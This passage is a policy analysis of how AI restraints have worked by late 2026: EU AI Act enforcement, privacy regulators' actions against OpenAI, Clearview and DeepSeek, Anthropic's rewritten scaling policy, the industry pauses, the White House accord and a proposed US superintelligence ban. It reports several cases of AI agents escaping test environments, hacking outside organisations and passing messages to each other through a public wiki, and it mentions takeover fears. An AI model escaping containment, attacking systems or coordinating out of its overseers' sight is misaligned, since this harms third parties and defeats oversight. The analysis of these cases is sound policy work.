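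None of the eight bans limits how capable a model can be, and the largest developers earn most of their money from products such as chatbots and programming tools. A company that never planned to score citizens loses nothing when the law forbids it. The bans may have stopped some employers, police forces and small software firms, but they are a weak test of whether a law can restrain a frontier developer.

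A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the hypothetical developer with a €20 billion turnover, the maximum fine would be €1.4 billion, less than the €2 billion it stood to gain.

### Duties on model makers

The Act's other rules matter more to frontier developers. Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model may pose "systemic risk", its maker must also test it, reduce the risks of large-scale harm, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose this risk. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of turnover.

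A developer doesn't need a permit to train or release such a model, so these duties are not a prohibition. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, can turn them into one by restricting access to a model. It has had that power since 2 August 2026, along with the power to evaluate models and fine their makers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said in *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

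The Commission's AI Office enforces the duties on model makers. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office also enforces the bans for AI systems that a company builds on its own model and for those inside very large online platforms and search engines. These systems include ChatGPT and Grok. National authorities oversee most other systems.

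| Rule | Applies from | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% |
| Duties on model makers | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Labelling of chatbots and AI-made content | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Ban on AI-made intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| Duties on high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

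The last row shows the effect of the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, schools, border control and critical infrastructure, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The deadline for makers of these systems to comply moved from August 2026 to December 2027. For systems that are safety components in regulated products, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

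### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

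In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), by late November the Commission had sent the two American companies more questions, asking how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, what they had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. A company can be fined for a misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

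By early December the Commission had not announced a fine under the Act, but the lack of fines doesn't show whether companies were obeying it. The 30 or more companies without a published summary are some evidence that they weren't, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so some of these companies may have been within the law. Other companies may have complied without being fined, since the office has no reason to fine a company that publishes its summary after a phone call. Four months is also a short time in which to impose a fine. American regulators took more than five months on average to fine a paper mill that had reported its own breach.

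Under draft EU rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the AI Office would have five years to fine a company for a breach. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, so the office could fine a company as late as 2036 for a breach in 2026. A fine that late could still take money from a developer, but an order to withdraw the model would be pointless.

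Outsiders have few ways to report a model maker. Help Net Security notes that the public complaint tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models. Businesses that build products on a model can complain about its maker, and people who work with the company can report it anonymously. To learn of breaches inside a laboratory, the office will depend heavily on those people and on what the company chooses to report.

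### ChatGPT leaves Italy for four weeks

Privacy regulators acted against AI companies long before the AI Office could. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people it was using their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and offered refunds to subscribers.

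The Garante then listed what OpenAI had to change, and the service returned on 28 April. OpenAI had published more about its use of personal data, given Europeans a form to object to its use of their data for training, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. The changes were modest, since users could lie about their age and OpenAI did not retrain the model without the disputed data. But OpenAI made them in four weeks, and is unlikely to have made them that month without the order.

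OpenAI had good reason to comply, since it was losing Italian users every week it stayed offline and adding a form and a notice took little effort. Other European privacy authorities had begun to coordinate their own inquiries, so a long dispute in Italy could have put a much larger market at risk.

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the same service, but the fine achieved less than the earlier ban. OpenAI appealed, saying the fine was disproportionate and nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy over the relevant period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. If the authority had relied on the fine alone, OpenAI could have kept the service unchanged for three years and paid nothing.

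### Clearview AI does not pay

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool that searches them. European authorities found that it had no legal basis for holding photographs of Europeans' faces. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete the data. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had ignored its order. In 2024 the Netherlands fined the company €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more if it continued the violations.

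Those fines come to about €96 million, and no authority has reported collecting any of it. Clearview says it has no offices or customers in the EU and that European privacy law doesn't apply to it. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch fine unenforceable. Britain also fined the company £7.5 million, and the two sides then spent years in court over whether the British regulator had jurisdiction.

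Clearview also kept collecting faces, and its database grew from about 10 billion images in late 2021 to more than 30 billion by the time of the Dutch fine. It appears to have stayed out of the European market, where police forces risk fines for using its tool. Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police for this in 2021. European law has therefore probably limited Clearview's deployment, because authorities could punish its customers, but it has had no visible effect on the company's collection of faces.

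European regulators had difficulty restraining Clearview even though its practices were widely known. The Dutch authority looked into holding the company's directors personally responsible, which could at least have made it harder for them to travel to Europe. Legal action was more successful in the United States, where Clearview had assets and customers to lose. To settle a lawsuit in Illinois in 2022, the company agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies in the country.

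The AI Act's ban on scraping faces may not change much for Clearview. The ban covers systems that a company sells or uses in the EU, and Clearview can say it does neither. The ban could mainly affect European start-ups that might otherwise have copied Clearview.

### Grok and the ban on intimate images

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs, and it often did. Some of the pictures showed children. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Grok contributed to millions of sexually explicit images made without consent.

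Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026. Malaysia followed the next day, and the Philippines within a week. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. All three countries had restored access by the start of February, after the company promised safeguards. The blocks led to a partial fix, since journalists who tested Grok after the change could still get sexualised images from it.

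It is hard to say how much the blocks contributed, because regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations in the same week, and advertisers and politicians were complaining. Each of the three countries that blocked Grok probably provided little of xAI's revenue, so the company may have worried more that richer countries would block it too.

The European Commission took the slower route of opening a formal investigation of X over Grok in January, under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission had opened an earlier investigation of X, on other matters, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. A regulator must prove its case before it fines a company, which can keep the service running meanwhile, whereas a block takes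 effect at once and the company has to persuade the government to lift it. But a block also cuts off lawful users, and a mistaken one can do a lot of damage before a court corrects it.

European legislators then banned the technology itself. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has forbidden AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that companies may not sell a system designed to make such material, or any system without reasonable measures to prevent it from doing so, and that users may not use a system to make such material. The rule on preventive measures is the important one for large developers because it covers general-purpose tools such as Grok as well as dedicated "nudify" apps.

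The meaning of "reasonable" is still unsettled. The Commission has published only draft guidelines and will take comments on them until 8 January 2027. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* relays a warning that many national authorities may lack the legal powers to enforce the ban. Operators of small apps hosted abroad could also ignore European fines, as Clearview has.

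The Commission seems to have anticipated this. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their app stores, search engine and social networks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). An anonymous app maker has little reason to fear EU penalties, but Apple can remove the app and has a large European business to protect. American export controls similarly rely on Nvidia and its resellers.

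### Bans without anyone to watch them

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that strict prohibitions are the least enforced. Their survey covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, including Britain, Brazil, India and Japan. Five researchers read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and coded 101 documents provision by provision as they stood at the end of July 2026. They also recorded when a complete search found no rule on a subject. They left out defence and court rulings.

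They found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI and noted whether each one specified a way to detect a breach. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 (69%) did not. The figure for all 127 was 56%, which implies that conditional bans and milder restrictions together lacked one about half the time.

Schwab and colleagues attribute the difference to where legislators put each kind of rule. Absolute bans tend to be in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on victims, the police or public criticism to expose breaches. Conditional bans are mostly part of administrative regimes that already have supervisors. In the EU, for example, 90% of prohibitions are conditional and most of them specify a means of detection.

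The conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers coded what the documents contain and did not measure whether anyone enforces them. A law can be enforced without explaining how to detect violations, as burglary laws are. Some of the 127 prohibitions come from voluntary guidance or unpassed bills, which no one could enforce however well they were drafted.

More worryingly, the survey found that more than half of the prohibitions that mention detection rely on the regulated organisation to monitor itself. Only 14% of them, or about eight of the 127 prohibitions, identify somebody else to do it. No prohibition gives any dedicated AI regulator, including the AI Office, a duty to look for breaches. Self-reporting worked well enough for the paper mills because they were measuring a known pollutant, but a company that must watch for "manipulation" has much more room to decide that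 it has found none.

Most of the prohibitions also can't be enforced until somebody has tried what they forbid, because 90 forbid a use of AI and only 24 forbid a capability. An authority can test a model for a dangerous capability before its release, but only a fifth of the bans on capabilities are legally binding. None of the bans sets a capability threshold at which it applies, so an authority that tested a model would have to decide for itself what counted as failing.

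### Which incidents OpenAI had to report

A duty to report incidents is meant to give regulators some information they can't collect themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Both companies had briefed the Commission before the incidents became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

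Outsiders uncovered another case. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, to store results and pass answers to one another. In some cases they also tried to exploit the site's security flaws. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when (ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026)). Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported promptly or only after the researchers had found the edits.

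A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. It is uncertain whether OpenAI broke the law, because the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before a model maker has to report it.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A break-in at another company's servers might qualify if it does enough damage, but thousands of agents leaving notes on a wiki might not, even though many people would find that more alarming than an ordinary data breach. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates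 AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The timing is also vague, because a company must report "without undue delay" rather than within a set number of days. A court could still find that six months was undue, so Schwab and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they argue that such a duty has no point at which a company breaches it. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed does set deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But its signatories largely decide whether a near miss is serious enough to report to the office, and no binding rule in the survey requires anyone to report one.

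The larger dispute is whether the Act covers testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market, which would exclude most of these incidents. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as Punto Informatico reports in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. That reading is sensible as policy, though the companies may well challenge it in court. It would also let a developer keep a dangerous model in its laboratory for months without coming under the Act, until the model escaped. OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its work after these incidents.

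### What reaches rivals

The duties on model makers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. An American developer that pays to comply therefore has some assurance that its competitors for European customers must pay too. The AI Office's 2026 requests to Chinese firms suggest that it intends to apply the rules to them.

Applying the same rule to rival developers achieves little if one of them can ignore it. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it used Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and European law didn't apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing the data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download and run. Two years earlier, OpenAI had changed its service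 within a month of a similar order from the Garante because it wanted to sell subscriptions in Europe, where DeepSeek had much less to lose.

Collecting a fine also requires assets that a court can reach. Google and Microsoft have such assets in Europe, including offices, data centres and bank accounts. If a company has none there, the authorities have to work through others, such as app stores, cloud providers and business customers. This works better against a paid service that European firms rely on than against a free model that someone can copy.

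Even if every company obeys a rule in Europe, their conduct elsewhere may not change. Schwab and colleagues recount Christoph's argument that developers can easily vary AI compliance by market. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full documentation, because the expensive part, training the model, is already done. They contrast this with Iradukunda's earlier argument that the safety measures in the code of practice apply to the model itself and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Both are probably right about different duties. A developer can publish a summary of training data only in Europe, but one that makes a model safer before release will usually sell the safer model everywhere. OpenAI's response to the Garante in 2023 consisted mostly of measures that could be limited to Europe.

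### Products withheld and rules postponed

Companies that dislike a European rule can also withhold their products from Europe. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had asked questions. In 2024 Meta, citing regulatory uncertainty, said it would not release models in the EU if they could process images. Critics of European regulation argue that it deprives Europeans of useful technology without making anyone else safer.

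A company that withholds a product gives up sales it would otherwise have made, which shows that the rule restrains it. Google also used the delay to change what it told users about their data. But if a company withholds a model from the EU and sells it everywhere else, its capability grows as fast as before, and Europeans lose the most. A company's threat to leave is less credible for a paid product, because the EU has around 450 million people and many rich businesses that a competitor would readily serve.

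Lobbying for delay is cheaper than leaving. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act's main duties for two years. They got 16 months for most high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. Still, companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than necessary, and they may wait longer before preparing for the next deadline.

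The duties on frontier developers kept their original dates, although the same business leaders had wanted those postponed too. It is less certain that the Commission will enforce them. Anton Leicht, a critic of the Act whose views Schwab and colleagues discuss, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. Uuk reports that in November the Future Society, two other groups and several researchers urged EU leaders to take every step the law allows, from evaluating models to removing them from the market and fining their makers. They also asked for ways to check what developers report about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties still depend on the companies' own declarations.

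## AI companies' own promises to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training and releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety policies within a year. No law required these policies, and the companies themselves interpreted them and could amend them. Comparing them with legal bans is useful because they show how far a developer will hold back when hardly anyone outside the company can force it to.

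### The pledge and the rewrite

Anthropic's policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In 2024, Anthropic described this as its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

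The pledge had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that a new model would help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with the stricter filters and security that its policy required. But eight days earlier it had narrowed the security standard so that its safeguards no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that models at that level didn't warrant such protection. That may be right, but the timing suggests that the company changed the rule to match the security it had ready.

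On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the pledge in a complete rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company argues there that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on with weaker protections, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

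Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change from inside the company, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He also accepted that people had easily got the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, one critic said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way.

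Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in 2023, when the company already had rivals. Anthropic concedes in the new policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The difference was that its models were closer to the thresholds. The pledge restricted Anthropic very little while its models were far below the thresholds, and the company withdrew it when it might soon have become a serious restriction.

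Breaking the promise does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much either. Its revenue kept growing quickly, and in November investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares. Some researchers may have declined to join it, or trusted it less, but outsiders cannot count them.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's new policy still contains two commitments to delay, both of which depend on what competitors do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead set general rules that they may relax. The table compares Anthropic's clauses with those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

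| Developer | When the clause applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | It delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk | It delays until its own safeguards are as good |
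| OpenAI | A rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | It may not adopt some of its own |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must confirm what the rival has done, announce that it is lowering its safeguards, judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's clause gives the company more discretion, because it refers to the industry as a whole and doesn't specify how many careless competitors are enough to trigger it.

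Conditional promises like these make sense in the two-firm example, where a firm that holds back alone does worst. But Anthropic's clauses don't cover the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. To apply them, Anthropic would also need to know about competitors' unreleased models and safeguards, and it admits that it often won't.

Anthropic's policy came close to a test in November. Its threshold for automated research is AI that could make two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told prospective shareholders it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, the company had written that its newest released model had probably not met the threshold.

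Neither delay clause seems to have applied. American rivals were only a few months behind, so Anthropic could hardly claim that no competitor would soon catch up, and the break-in at Hugging Face made it hard to claim strong evidence that every competitor had its models under control. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it reached a threshold of this kind without the required safeguards. The rewrite removed that possible obligation about nine months before it might have mattered.

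Some published promises are now legally binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic wrote a separate framework for that law. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees this as evidence that a company will give the state one document and keep another "for real". Keeping them separate lets Anthropic make its own policy more ambitious, and later weaken it without risking a fine.

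### What stopped in 2026

Developers did hold back in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. OpenAI paused training in the summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and again in September. It also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic halted some of its evaluations and training environments after its models broke into outside organisations during tests.

The Hugging Face case shows why a company might need to stop. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI then erased the agents' message board and rebuilt the service they had relied on, but once the evaluations resumed, the agents needed only days to set up another board. A pause may achieve very little if it ends before the company understands the cause of the problem.

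OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests for the same fault. It found three break-ins, then a fourth. Paper mills similarly cleaned up after a neighbour was fined, though in this case no authority had punished OpenAI.

Anthropic's delay to pretraining in November was different because no incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes two further measures.

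| What Anthropic stopped | How long | What continued | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next models | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller research projects | Still stopped |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | Sales of existing models | Still stopped at the last report, on 30 November |
| Use of each new frontier model in research on its successors | 14 days after training | Research with older models | In force as an experiment |

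Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers. These transfers may slow the company more than the delay, because it can start a training run in January but might not move the people back.

### Did the delay cost Anthropic ground?

The six-week delay that Amodei announced is nearly half of a three-month lead. Google DeepMind was not slowing down, and the day before the announcement, it had credited self-improvement for a jump in its Gemini models' performance. But Anthropic's smaller projects will make up some of the lost time, as Amodei acknowledged in a note that UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes.

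Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026), though one day's trading can't isolate the effect of the delay. The commercial cost won't be visible until 2027, because the postponed models would not have been on sale in November anyway.

The delay is also small compared with Anthropic's existing pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. If the company lost six full weeks of progress in a year at that pace, it would still advance about 1.8 times as far as the year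 before.

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and its researchers disagreed about some of the findings. Anthropic also redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, but the redactions make it harder to check whether the company is slowing down.

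### Why they stopped

Even without a safety policy, a company that cared only about profit might well have paused after the break-ins. A developer whose agents attack another company's servers can expect lawsuits, worried customers and questions from regulators, and more training of the same kind could lead to more attacks. The European Commission was asking both OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents.

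Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain that way, though self-interest probably played some part. Stolen weights would let a competitor run the model without paying to train it, so developers have their own reasons to protect them. Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion and could afford to wait. And Amodei was about to ask Congress to slow the whole industry, a request that would sound more sincere after his own company had slowed down.

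Staff may matter more than any of these, because a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose the company for some responsible practice, and that other companies became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates told them this.

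He has an interest in believing this, and candidates gain by telling him what he wants to hear. But if he is even partly right, employees impose a penalty that no policy mentions. They can also see what happens inside the company, which outsiders can't. Their influence would weaken if AI systems took over more of the research, as Anthropic expects them to.

### "None can slow the others"

Amodei's case for joint restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) rests on two developments that year. He argues that AI has begun to speed up the building of better AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to control it. He also points to the bad behavior of OpenAI's agents, and fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet.

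Amodei proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI soon promised to do the same. Amodei thought some forms of the second step would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

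Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leadership compared the proposal to a Cold War playbook. Elon Musk supported Amodei but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would limit deployment, but companies would keep building more capable systems.

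The pauses show that a firm can slow down alone for a few weeks, so the claim that none can is too strong if taken literally. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more careful, writing that each company can slow its own work but "None can slow the others." Nothing that happened in 2026 contradicts this. Anthropic released its model slightly later, and no major rival announced a matching delay in the days that followed.

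Amodei's proposals give a rough measure of how much competition matters. He suggested a law that might make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Amodei calls it an experiment that may grow longer, and a company might reasonably start small, but the wait he suggested for everyone is at least four times as long.

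This supports his argument that voluntary restraint will be too short, but it doesn't show that 14 days is the most a firm could survive. Dave Karpf objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all. A leading company can slow down more easily than its rivals, and it gains more if every company keeps its current position.

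### What one company could do first

Rosenbacke and colleagues looked for a step that would not put the first company to take it at a disadvantage. They propose that a developer start by publishing who inside the company can stop a project, who outside it checks that decision, and what happens when the company builds systems faster than anyone can check them. Under their proposal, each answer must include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop that somebody has used or tested, and a company that has never stopped anything should say so.

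They also want developers to publish two times for every new generation of models: how long the company took to build it, and how long an independent team with full access took to finish a review defined in advance. If building keeps getting faster and reviewing doesn't, outsiders can see early on that reviews are falling behind. Neither time shows that a model is safe, since a long review can still be a bad one. The company would also state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step.

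None of this requires a company to reveal how its models work or to slow down, so competitors gain little from it. The harder steps come later, first a contract that lets an outsider halt certain training runs and releases, and then a law. The four researchers took much of this from banking, where supervisors work inside a bank, don't depend on it for their pay and can freeze its products. Evaluators at AI companies also work inside the companies but have no such power. These powers help little if supervisors don't use them. Switzerland's regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but didn't use its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

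In the paper, the researchers argue from other industries, including fifty older arrangements they examined, and accept that this can't prove the plan would work for AI. Publication alone would restrain a developer only if staff, customers or investors punished it for an embarrassing answer. But if Anthropic had published in October the conditions for starting its next training run, everyone could now see whether the six-week delay followed from those conditions or from a decision by Amodei.

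Even the modest promise about evaluators has been hard to keep in full. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with them. Mowshowitz welcomed this but reports that the laboratories are not giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers some of the same subjects. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

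The one-page accord calls on each company to monitor what its models can do, make sure they don't hack other systems, have an internal team test those controls, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also creates no common auditor or single testing method.

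None of the four measures requires a company to stop anything. A company that found a dangerous fault would have to fix it, but could decide whether to keep training in the meantime. The executives did agree that governments might later turn the measures into law.

The accord has shown little sign yet of changing what the companies do. Anthropic has outside evaluators, but both it and OpenAI had promised to use them more than two weeks before the accord. METR's study of Anthropic began even earlier. Meta and xAI would be better tests because neither had made such a prominent promise beforehand. If they hire auditors with real access, the accord will deserve some of the credit.

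AI companies' record on earlier promises to the White House gives some idea of what to expect from their promises to stop. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies accepted eight voluntary commitments, including outside testing and protection of model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

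These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't say so would get no credit for it. An impressive published description, meanwhile, might earn a company a higher score than it deserved. The researchers also did not try to establish what the companies would have done without the commitments. Under the new accord, auditors will report to a committee of each company's board. Unless the companies publish those reports, outsiders will again be scoring them on what they choose to disclose.

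## Proposed bans on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026, six days before President Trump and the technology executives signed their accord. The bill would force the executives' companies to stop developing superintelligence. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. Neither chamber has voted on it.

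### What the Act would forbid

The Act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the term includes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, and AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that the ban also covers owning or funding such a system.

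The same ban would apply to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. HK01 also lists evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

A temporary pause would cover every system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the figure at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause, or deploy an unreleased one. Companies could apparently keep selling models they had already released. But the ban on modification, read literally, would stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a security flaw.

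The pause under Sanders's proposed superintelligence ban would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before each public release.

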